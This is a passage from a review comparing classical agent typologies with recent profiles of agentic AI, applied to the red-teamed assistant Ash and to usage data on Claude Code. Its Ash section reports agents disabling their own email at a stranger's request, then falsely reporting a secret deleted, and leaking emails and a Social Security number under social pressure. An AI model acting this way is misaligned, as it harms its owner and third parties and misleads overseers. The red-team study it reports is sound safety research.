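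An idea can influence a paper that doesn't cite its original source, because it may have arrived through other works. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could have learned of earlier scales of automation through the 2016 review. A shared source can also be hard to spot when it is cited differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Wooldridge's 1999 chapter, while Bent cites the book that contains it under the name of its editor, Gerhard Weiss.

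Papers that cite earlier work do not always describe it accurately. Franklin and Graesser required every agent to be reactive and counted a thermostat as an agent, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the taxonomy helped to distinguish "reactive programs from genuine artificial agents". Bent credits Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook with defining agents by autonomy, perception, persistence, adaptation and the pursuit of goals, but the definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote from the same book requires only sensing and acting.

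Bent also dates the first discussion of agenticness as a spectrum to Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995. Sheridan and Verplank had already published their ten levels of automation in 1978, and Genesereth and Nilsson had arranged agents in order in 1987.

Some recent work openly adopts a classical scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the driving levels, and Amazon's guidance for developers restates Nwana's 1996 typology of software agents. A 2026 experiment on causal attribution (how people decide who or what caused an outcome) takes its notion of autonomy from Bradshaw, whose 2013 article with colleagues separated self-sufficiency from self-directedness.

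## Which current dimensions are old, which are new, and what was dropped?

Sorting the current dimensions into old and new requires comparing what they distinguish as well as checking what their papers cite. A paper can repeat an old idea without citing earlier work, or cite earlier work but propose a quite different idea.

### A test for inheritance

The test has three outcomes:

- A dimension is inherited if it draws the same distinction as an older scheme and its authors cite that scheme.
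- It is rediscovered if it draws the same distinction and they don't.
- It is new if no classical scheme drew the distinction.

Dimensions with similar names may measure different things. One way to check is to look for two systems that differ on one dimension but not the other. If such a pair is easy to find, the dimensions are similar only in name.

The autonomy scale of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel is the clearest inheritance, because they openly adapted it from SAE's driving levels. A missing citation is weaker evidence of where a dimension came from. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, illustrates independent execution with cars capable of "level 3" driving. That is SAE's term, but the paper cites Chan and colleagues beside it, presumably by mistake. "Rediscovered" therefore means only that a paper doesn't credit the earlier work.

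These are the results for the main pairs:

| Current dimension | Closest classical idea | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecification (Chan and colleagues) | Open delegation | Rediscovered |
| Goal complexity, environmental complexity, independent execution (Shavit and colleagues) | The three ALFUS axes | Rediscovered, with breadth added |
| Adaptability (Shavit and colleagues) | Learning agent | Verbal likeness |
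| Learning and adaptation (Bent) | Learning agent | Inherited |
| Acting for reasons (Dung) | Strong agency | Mostly verbal likeness |
| Directness of impact (Chan and colleagues) | Levels of automation | Rediscovered |
| Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Range and effectiveness of actions | Half old, half new |
| Generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Nwana's "versatile" | New as a scale |

### Leaving the method open

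Chan and colleagues use "underspecification" to mean accomplishing a goal "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished". This closely resembles Falcone and Castelfranchi's open delegation, which also separates the goal from the means of achieving it.

Chan and colleagues don't cite the theory of delegation, which shares their idea of underspecification. They credit principal–agent theory instead, and add that Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent already captures the idea. For the word, they cite a 2020 machine learning paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, where it means something different. There, a training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well in tests but behave differently in use.

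The one real difference is that Falcone and Castelfranchi grade the request, while Chan and colleagues grade the system's ability to handle open requests. Under the first approach, "book the 8:00 train" and "get me to Rome by noon" get different grades even if the same assistant receives both. Under the second, the assistant gets a single score, which is more useful for comparing products but less useful for explaining a particular failure. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. To explain this, we need to know what the request left open, such as how much the assistant could spend.

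### Goals, environments and independence

The closest match in the table is between three of OpenAI's four dimensions and the three axes of ALFUS. Shavit and colleagues ask how challenging a system's goal would be for a human, how complex the environments are in which it can achieve the goal, and how far it can do so "with limited human intervention or supervision". An early account of ALFUS by Messina and Albus lists task complexity, environmental complexity and human involvement. The OpenAI paper's bibliography lists no ALFUS publication.

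Huang and colleagues used the example of a washing machine to argue that needing little supervision is not enough, and Chan and colleagues made the same argument sixteen years later with factory robots. Anyone who starts from freedom from intervention and considers a few household appliances is likely to reach the same conclusion, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the later paper borrowed from the earlier one.

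The match is inexact because OpenAI's dimensions also measure breadth. Goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and a program that plays any board game scores higher for environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. ALFUS evaluators score one mission at a time, so a rescue robot that could also inspect pipelines would get the same score for its rescue mission as one that could do nothing else.

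### Adapting and learning

Adaptability, the remaining OpenAI dimension, is how well a system can "adapt and react to novel or unexpected circumstances". Russell and Norvig's learning agent uses feedback on its results to change the part of the program that selects actions. A system can have either ability without the other. For example, a chess program that never learns can find a good move in a position nobody has seen before, while a thermostat that learns from complaints when to switch on the heating can do nothing about a broken boiler.

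Shavit and colleagues mention that developers give language models a web browser to help with adaptability. Looking something up changes the information the system has about its current task, much as a reflex agent with internal state updates its description of the world, but it may not change how the system handles the next task. Adaptability is closest to the classical property of reactivity, but it also depends on how unusual the event is.

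Bent's "learning and adaptation" dimension counts as inherited, since Bent cites Russell and Norvig for adaptability. Bent separates improving over time from coping with problems as they arise, and puts the second under autonomy. OpenAI's adaptability therefore overlaps more with Bent's autonomy than with Bent's "learning and adaptation", so matching the two profiles by dimension name would compare the wrong scores.

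### Reasons

Dung's intentional systems must be able to reflect on their reasons, which strong agency never required. A BDI taxi that communicates with other taxis is a strong agent. It drops its plan to take the motorway when the motorway closes, but it never evaluates whether its reasons for acting are good, so it would not meet Dung's condition.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Dung's account in a philosophical tradition, alongside Donald Davidson and Alvin Goldman, in which acting requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. What Dung says about reflection is similar to another tradition they describe, from Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, in which people form attitudes about their own attitudes. One of their examples is someone who decides that anxiety shouldn't drive their eating. Wooldridge and Jennings also drew on philosophers, especially Dennett, so a shared background explains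 the resemblance between their account and Dung's at least as well as borrowing does.

### Effects on the world

Franklin and Graesser suggested in passing that one could classify agents by the range and effectiveness of their actions. This differs from directness of impact, which Chan and colleagues define as the extent to which a system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human". A program that advises a central bank on interest rates has far greater effects than one that switches off a lamp, but it acts less directly.

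Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation are a better match, because their middle levels differ in whether the computer needs a person's approval before it acts. Chan and colleagues don't cite Sheridan. They take their definition of autonomy from George Bekey's 2005 robotics textbook and write that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact in their scheme.

Franklin and Graesser's suggestion is closer to one part of the efficacy score of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, an agent's control over its environment. In a footnote, they propose measuring this control by "empowerment", an agent's capacity to influence what it will sense later. In the theory of information this is:

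empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what it senses afterwards, and I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If a thermostat can switch the heating on or off and its next reading always shows which it did, its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Franklin and Graesser's payroll program has 0 bits, because its cheques don't change its next input. Empowerment thus turns one of Franklin and Graesser's conditions for being an agent, that its actions affect what it senses in future, into a quantity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote that condition elsewhere in their paper, but don't connect it to empowerment.

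They put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1 and call anything from 0.67 up comprehensive impact. If we rescale empowerment by dividing it by the most bits the actions could convey, the thermostat scores 1, although it controls only a room's temperature. Efficacy therefore needs its other part, which reflects how much an environment matters to human life and well-being. No classical scheme graded environments in this way. ALFUS graded environments by how hard they are to work in, and Parasuraman and colleagues treated possible harm as a reason to choose a lower level of automation, not as part of the level.

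### Breadth

Nwana's secondary attributes of agents include versatility, which means having many goals or performing a variety of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define generality as the ability to "operate effectively across different roles, contexts, cognitive tasks" or economically valuable tasks. Both concepts distinguish a system with one job from a system with several. But versatility covers both an assistant that handles email and travel and a system that could do most human intellectual work, while a generality scale places them far apart.

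Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on the levels of Morris and colleagues. They cite Marcus Hutter's AIXI as the theoretical limit, an idealized mathematical agent that could learn any computable pattern but that no computer can run. The agent typologies of the 1990s have no equivalent to the upper half of this scale, probably because nobody had a system to put there.

It is less clear whether breadth belongs in a profile of agenticness. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from the generality of a system's capabilities, but they count the range of its goals as part of goal complexity. A system that gained many new skills would therefore score higher on agenticness, which is supposed to be separate from generality.

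### What the profiles dropped or weakened

Social ability was one of the four properties of weak agency, but none of the profiles by Chan and colleagues, Shavit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, or Bent has a separate dimension for it. Other dimensions include it instead. For example, Bent counts coordination with other agents towards environmental interaction when rating the simulated people of Smallville, a virtual town run by language models.

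Agent communication has changed in a similar way. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 current protocols on three layers: delivery, shared format, and whether both sides understand a message in the same way. Most protocols did well on the first two but offered little for the third. If one agent tells another to "book a flight to Springfield", the protocol can deliver the instruction correctly but has no standard step for asking which Springfield. The second agent may still ask if it uses a language model, but someone has to arrange this in a prompt or in the surrounding code.

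Older languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL labelled each message by the act it performed, such as asking or informing, and defined these labels formally in terms of beliefs and intentions. They also depended on hand-built ontologies, which are formal lists of shared concepts. Yuan and colleagues report that the languages were often too rigid for open-ended environments, so developers had a reason to give them up, even though this meant losing the formally defined labels.

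Most recent profiles have also dropped explicit mental states. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require them, because a robot could find its way around a room without anything like a person's beliefs about the room. Bent uses the word "agenticness" partly to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency". Chan and colleagues keep the goals from Dennett's intentional stance but leave out the beliefs. They call a system goal-directed to the degree that it acts "as if" someone had designed or trained it for an objective. Dung's profile is the main exception.

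Franklin and Graesser required every agent to persist over time by running continuously. Shavit and colleagues mention long periods in their general description but have no separate dimension for persistence. Bent restores it as a dimension called "temporal coherence".

Temporal coherence differs slightly from Franklin and Graesser's continuity. A simple thermostat runs all winter but stores no memory of the past, so it has continuity but little coherence. An assistant that starts afresh for each request and reads its notes from the last one has coherence without running continuously. Bent's dimension is closer to the internal state that separated Genesereth and Nilsson's hysteretic agents from tropistic ones.

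The most useful idea to have been dropped may be autonomy as a relation to a particular person and goal. Bent cites the philosopher Vincent Müller for the view that autonomy is relational as well as graded, but gives each system a single level of autonomy, which depends largely on how well the system handles errors. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer of a model, the company that deploys it and the user, but don't score independence from each of them separately. A shopping assistant might buy things without asking its user and still be unable to exceed a limit set by the company that deployed it. Castelfranchi would have recorded these as two relations, neither of which an average score would describe.

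### What is new

Classical typologies were mostly for people who built, studied or operated agents. Recent profiles are also for people who write rules about agents, which changes what counts as a good score. On the Air Force's ladder, each higher level of autonomy counted as an advance, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited.

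Self-driving cars were already graded for regulation, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge. Applying such grades to systems that can work in many sectors at once is new. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) is an early use of a profile for oversight. It cites earlier attempts to define agents, including those by Franklin and Graesser and by Russell and Norvig, but doesn't choose between them and instead uses the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues. Developers disclosed a formal safety policy for only 19.4% of the agentic systems it covers and reported external safety evaluations for fewer than 10%.

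*The AI Agent Index* changed the definition of long-term planning that it borrowed from Chan and colleagues. Their definition includes making decisions that depend on one another over time, while the later one requires a system to reason about a problem, construct a plan and carry it out step by step. A game-playing program trained to pick good moves without constructing a plan could meet the original definition but not the later one. Within two years, the heading had come to separate programs that plan from programs that don't, a distinction central to the arguments of the 1980s.

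The other new element is placing systems on a dimension by their benchmark results. Tileworld gave rival designs a common test in 1990, but its users compared how well strategies scored, not how agentic the systems were. No classical typology had a measure comparable to task length, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest for goal complexity and which gives different evaluators at least a chance of agreeing.

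It also brings back an old confusion between doing a task well and being an agent. Bent complains that several agent benchmarks test proposed components of agency without defining an agent. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) adds that good results on single steps may not carry over to longer jobs. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time and errors are independent, it gets four steps in a row right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

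### Is "agentic AI" a new name for an old idea?

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Vicent Botti argues that "agentic AI" and "multiagentic" are new labels for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems. Botti supports this by matching new descriptions to old ones. IBM's example of agentic AI, a smart home in which one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances, is an ordinary multi-agent system. Developers now build planners that assign subtasks to other language models, but researchers organised agents in similar hierarchies decades ago.

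These matches are convincing, and the pairs compared above add several more, but they are quite easy to make because the properties of weak agency are broad enough to cover most systems that do anything useful without supervision. Botti gives fewer reasons to think that old solutions would work on new systems. Botti suggests that theories of coordination could help explain why language-model agents sometimes get stuck asking each other questions, but doesn't apply such a theory to a case. Botti also concedes that language models are a leap beyond a BDI agent with a fixed library of plans, since they can interpret an arbitrary instruction and break it into steps.

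*Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025) takes the opposite view, that modern agents "fundamentally differ from classical agents". Its main evidence is a table that describes traditional agents as having single, static goals, following fixed rules and suiting predictable environments, and modern agents as managing changing goals, reasoning about context and coping with open environments.

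That description is unfair to the older systems. BDI programs were built largely to choose between competing goals and to drop those that no longer made sense. Friday, the Electric Elves assistant, planned under uncertainty for a real research group around the clock. The table shows that the components have changed, with natural language replacing formal message types and a general model replacing hand-written plans, but it doesn't show a change in the concept of an agent.

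Derouiche and colleagues propose a replacement definition that requires an agent to be autonomous and collaborative, to use tools and to adapt through memory. Its problems are that it omits goals and would exclude an agent that works alone. Weak agency also excludes solitary agents, but it includes the pursuit of goals.

Benthall and Clark also call today's systems "something new", but for a different reason. They define agentic AI as a way of delivering software, comparable to renting it as an online service, in which an application carries out several connected steps within a company's operations. They give the example of a robot that explores the deep sea alone and collects unknown creatures. It would rank near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but Benthall and Clark consider it "extremely cool" rather than agentic AI in the sense that matters to businesses.

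This shows that a new market exists, which is consistent with Botti's position. Benthall and Clark also weaken the idea that language models make the systems new. They expect that smaller and simpler models will often be able to replace the large one once a company can test an application properly.

The survey by Yuan and colleagues is better evidence than any of these definitions because it compares working components. Current protocols leave out a function that the older languages tried to provide, as one would expect from Botti's warning about ignored research. But the older languages' version was often too brittle to use outside controlled settings, so bringing them back would not solve the problem.

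## Where does a language-model agent fall on the classical schemes?

If "agentic AI" is a new name for an old idea, the old typologies should be able to classify a current system. Ash is a good test case. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran this assistant in February 2026 and documented it in unusual detail in *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

### One agent and its parts

Ash ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It could write and run code, and it also handled email and chat. It had six parts:

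- Model: Kimi K2.5, a language model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same during use.
- Instructions: text files with Ash's name, personality, working rules and facts about its owner. OpenClaw shows them to the model on every turn.
- Tools: a command line, a web browser, an email account and the chat service Discord.
- Memory: a file of long-term notes, a log for each day and a way to search them.
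- Loop: OpenClaw sends text to the model, runs the commands that the model writes and returns the results to it. A turn starts when a message arrives, at scheduled times, or at a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes, when the agent goes through a checklist.
- Permissions: Ash had a virtual machine of its own, which ran day and night. It could run any command there and change any file in its workspace, including its own instructions.

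The harness is everything except the model. *Phronix* (2026) places agency in the loop, because a model by itself can only produce text and keeps nothing between calls.

### Two weeks in the laboratory

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break Ash and five similar agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it.

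One researcher who was not Ash's owner gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she insisted, it suggested resetting its whole email setup, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Ash lost access to its mail, but the message stayed in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash still reported that the secret was gone, and its owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

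Another outsider claimed to be in a hurry and got Ash to send a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine emails unrelated to him. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. The agents resisted some requests, such as one for their configuration files. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen and did not estimate how often.

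One paper placed six language-model agents at L2 on Reuth Mirsky's six-level scale of autonomy (Mirsky is one of the paper's authors). An L2 agent carries out well-defined subtasks alone, and an L3 agent also recognises when a situation is beyond its competence and hands control to a person. The six agents could send email, run commands and manage files, but did not reliably recognise when they should defer to their owners.

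The agents did hand some things over, but not reliably. They passed suspicious emails on to their owners and readily asked for detailed instructions, which Ash did even after being told to work independently. Yet Ash did not ask its owner before disabling its email. Counting how often an agent consults someone would miss this problem, because Ash consulted people often but at the wrong times.

### Where does the agent end?

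To place Ash on Russell and Norvig's ladder, we first have to decide what counts as Ash.

If the agent is just the model during a single call, it is a simple reflex agent, or in Genesereth and Nilsson's terms a tropistic agent with some randomness added, because the model keeps no state from earlier calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes such a call as p_θ(y | x), the probability that a model with weights θ continues the text x with y.

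However, its percept is unusual because the harness sends the conversation so far along with each new message, so a single percept can contain a long history. The call therefore computes much the same function as the table-driven agent, from percept sequences to actions, but uses weights instead of a table. If a model can read 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and each token is one of 100,000 possibilities, the table would need about 10^640,000 entries for full-length inputs alone, far more than the table for chess.

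If we treat one run of the loop as the agent, it looks like a goal-based agent. The system tries a command, reads the error message and tries another. It has internal state, and the text it works from includes a description of what it should achieve.

If we draw the agent's boundary around the whole two-week deployment, Ash also seems to learn. A correction on Monday can go into its notes or instructions and change what it does on Tuesday. This is learning in Russell and Norvig's sense if the notes and instructions are part of the agent. If the agent is only the model, it has learned nothing, because its weights haven't changed.

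| Boundary | What lasts from step to step | Closest class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model call | Nothing | Simple reflex agent |
| One run of the loop | The conversation and any changed files | Goal-based agent |
| The whole deployment | Also notes and edited instructions | Goal-based agent that learns |

Researchers differ on whether an agent's memory is part of the agent. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes the memory as "externalized", while *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes an "internal memory space" in the agent. If Ash's notes are outside the agent, reading them is sensing, writing them is acting, and Ash is a reflex agent that leaves messages for itself. If they are inside, Ash has internal state. The machine does the same thing under either description, so no experiment could show which is right. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this question with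 a debate in philosophy about whether a notebook that someone reliably consults is part of that person's mind.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) tries to reconcile the old and new accounts by treating the classical definitions as describing what an agent must do, and the harness as how the agent does it. This works for the definition of an agent as something that senses and acts. It does not determine which grade a language-model agent belongs to, because the graded schemes classify programs, and we still have to specify which program we mean.

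For most practical purposes, it is better to classify the deployment than the model alone, since a model without tools cannot delete anything. The choice also affects test results. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi but played reasonably once explicit reasoning and checking steps were added around them, so a score for the model alone would have been a poor guide to how the system played.

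### Goals in text and goals in weights

A goal-based agent's program has to contain a description of its goal and use it to choose actions. A request such as "delete this email" meets the first condition because it appears as readable text in the model's input. We can check the second by changing the request to "archive this email" and seeing whether the commands change.

But a sentence in the text controls behaviour less reliably than a goal in a classical planner. The planner's code compares each predicted state with the goal. Ash follows the sentence only because of the model's training, and sometimes it doesn't, as when it kept asking for instructions after its owner had told it to act on its own.

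A goal-based agent also predicts what its actions will lead to. Ash either made no prediction about whether the reset would cut off its own email or predicted wrongly. Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, the difficulty early AI researchers had in specifying everything an action does and does not change. Making no prediction would lower Ash's rung, but a wrong prediction would not, because an agent can still plan with an inaccurate model of the world. The record of the conversation is not enough to show which happened, since a model can write out a plan without using it, or predict something without writing it down.

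Goals in the weights are harder to establish. Training leaves a model with tendencies, such as doing what people ask, but a tendency is not an explicit goal. To show an explicit goal, researchers would need two kinds of evidence that van Duijn and colleagues distinguish: that a small classifier can be trained to read the supposed goal from the model's internal activity, and that altering this activity changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A similar approach has worked for board games, where editing a model's internal representation of the board changed its moves. For language-model agents working in a loop, van Duijn and colleagues found that both kinds of evidence were mostly absent.

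Ash is goal-based because of its text, and nobody knows whether its weights would also make it goal-based. The description of Ash contains no utility function. Developers use numerical rewards in training, but that happens before the agent starts work, as does the taxi designer's reasoning about when to signal.

### Initiative, persistence and motives

Of the four properties of weak agency, Ash clearly has social ability, although it uses English where the 1995 definition expected an agent-communication language. It reacts to a message at once, but may not notice other events until the next heartbeat, which is 15 minutes away on average. It can run many commands without anyone's intervention.

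Proactiveness is the doubtful property. An agent with a long task could write the remaining steps in its heartbeat checklist and do a few every half-hour. The checklist would then work like the stored intentions of a BDI agent. The six agents almost never used it this way, and people initiated most of their actions. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run, which may explain part of this, but Shapira and colleagues saw no such use without explicit instructions, even after upgrading the software. Ash therefore has weak agency only on a generous reading.

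OpenClaw keeps the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, but by Shoham's standard the file's name is not evidence of strong agency. Under Wooldridge and Jennings's stricter test, a system passes if its simplest consistent description requires beliefs and desires. Ash probably passes, because nobody has a short mechanical account of how Kimi K2.5 picks its words. But any other large language model would pass for the same reason, so the test does little to distinguish Ash from a chatbot.

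Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent run continuously separates these systems better. Ash's harness runs around the clock, and Ash's actions affect what it senses later, most obviously when it cut off its own mail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally starts when its user types a request and stops when it has finished or has a question. It meets the condition about future sensing, because it changes files and reads the results as it works. But it does not run between requests, which makes it more like the spell checker that someone runs on demand. Of two products built on the same model, one could therefore count as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition while the other does not.

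Luck and d'Inverno would call Ash an agent because it serves someone's goals, as a coffee cup does. They would call it an autonomous agent only if it has motivations. Its tendency to help is a reasonable candidate because, like greed, it leads to adopting particular goals, including a stranger's goal of reading other people's email. Ash's developer gave it this tendency, but the tyre-fitting robot's builders also supplied its motivations. If that robot is autonomous, it is hard to see why Ash is not. Ash does less well on Castelfranchi's account, which requires an autonomous agent to have a reason of its own for adopting another's goal. An urgent tone was enough to make Ash adopt the stranger's goal.

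The levels of help apply to single actions. Resetting the mail setup was critical help with the researcher's request to delete an email, because it was a different way to pursue the same result. Once she had approved the reset, it was literal help with that new request. Neither label reflects that the email was still there afterwards. The levels also allow for only one client, but Ash was helping one person and harmed another.

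### How long do agents work alone?

Six agents in one laboratory are a small sample. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use on a much larger scale, with data from late 2025 and early 2026. It measures how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat.

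By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users can also let it approve every action itself and interrupt if they object, which is between levels 6 and 7. They choose this setting more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in over 40%.

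Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Measured only by how often a supervisor steps in, one of Lassiter and Bent's measures, the agent would seem less autonomous with experienced users, although they gave it more freedom. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

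Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This looks more like Mirsky's L3 than anything Ash did, but Anthropic cautions that the questions may not come at the right moments.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that it doubles about every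 3.6 months.

These figures are consistent with Claude Code's 45 seconds because METR's horizon measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic's turn time measures how long the agent ran before it stopped. A fast agent could take ten minutes to finish a job that would take a person five hours. METR's tests also leave out interruptions by people and the consequences of mistakes.

The growth rate in METR's results is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times behind an earlier set of results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Real work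 may also be harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

The ALFUS axes help to explain such gaps:

| Case | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
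| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code edits one line, with approval | Low | Low | Low |
| An agent completes a 27-hour METR task | High | Low | High |
| Ash handles email among hostile strangers | Low to medium | High | Medium |

Long time horizons are weak evidence that an agent would be safe with an inbox that anyone can write to. A 27-hour task is difficult, but nobody in it is trying to trick the agent. Ash's tasks were mostly easy, and it failed because of the people around it.

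ALFUS has no axis for how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million agent actions for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The ratings are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but they show why a high score for independence is not alarming in itself.

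### Can a language model be an agent at all?

All the classifications so far use "agent" in the computer science sense, but many philosophers use the word more strictly. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) accepts that AI systems have agency if agency means only the capacity to act, but distinguishes an "AI agent" from an agent in the philosophical sense.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, explain the stricter sense by what is "up to" a system. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it is not up to a Mars rover whether it explores. They argue that what an agent does must always depend on three things: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of things it can do, and its environment. Its actions and goals must in turn change these. They concluded that the language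 models of 2024 were not yet agents.

They reject the suggestion, from the philosophers Symons and Abumusab, that we should study agency in degrees without a threshold. One practical reason they give is that we trust agents like ourselves with responsibilities, but we only rely on machines and should keep safeguards around them. This reason is not very strong, because we keep safeguards around people too, such as when employers audit their employees' accounts, and people are still agents.

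*Transforming Agency* (2024) gives three conditions for autonomous agency, drawn from theories that tie the mind to the body. It finds that a language model such as ChatGPT, which it calls a "library-that-talks", is not a product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and only partly originates its interactions.

Both papers mainly assess models, and some of their objections are weaker against a whole deployment. Ash has an individual history in its notes, can rewrite its own instructions, and was affected by its own actions when it lost its email. Heartbeats let it start an interaction, although a timer prompts it to. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil even suggested that combining a memory architecture with tools might lead to artificial agency, and OpenClaw has both.

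Two objections remain. The first is that a deployment like Ash, unlike an animal, can be restored to an earlier state if someone has kept a copy of its files, which makes its history less like an individual's. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) treats a coding agent as something researchers can restart from the same point as often as they like, with only the random draws differing. The second and larger objection is that Ash's goals came from its owner and from strangers, and the six agents rarely took up anything without instructions.

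*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that whether "agent" is a misnomer for systems without intrinsic goals depends largely on how demanding one's notion of agency is. That seems right, so more evidence about what these systems do will not end the dispute, though it could show whether they meet a particular condition, such as forming goals that nobody gave them.

### Which schemes still tell systems apart?

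The schemes can be compared on three current cases: a chatbot that answers one question, Claude Code with its default approvals, and Ash.

| Scheme | Chatbot, one answer | Claude Code, default approvals | Ash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russell and Norvig's ladder | Simple reflex | Goal-based | Goal-based, perhaps learning |
| Weak agency | No | Doubtful, little initiative | Doubtful, little initiative |
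| Strict test for mental terms | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Not an agent | Borderline | Agent |
| Luck and d'Inverno | At least an agent | At least an agent | At least an agent |
| Sheridan and Verplank | About 3 | 5 | About 7 |

Luck and d'Inverno's hierarchy and the test for mental terms both put all three systems in one class. Russell and Norvig's ladder separates the chatbot from the other two, but it would probably place most language-model agents on the goal-based rung, since they receive a request in text and work on it in a loop. Weak agency might separate them if someone specified how much initiative it requires.

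Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Franklin and Graesser's definition distinguish all three, and the ALFUS axes distinguish different uses of the same product. This is because they depend on permissions, running time and surroundings, which vary far more between current products than the basic design does. However, the upper levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the oldest, grade how much the computer reports and have no level for a computer that always reports but is sometimes wrong, as Ash was when it reported that the email was gone.
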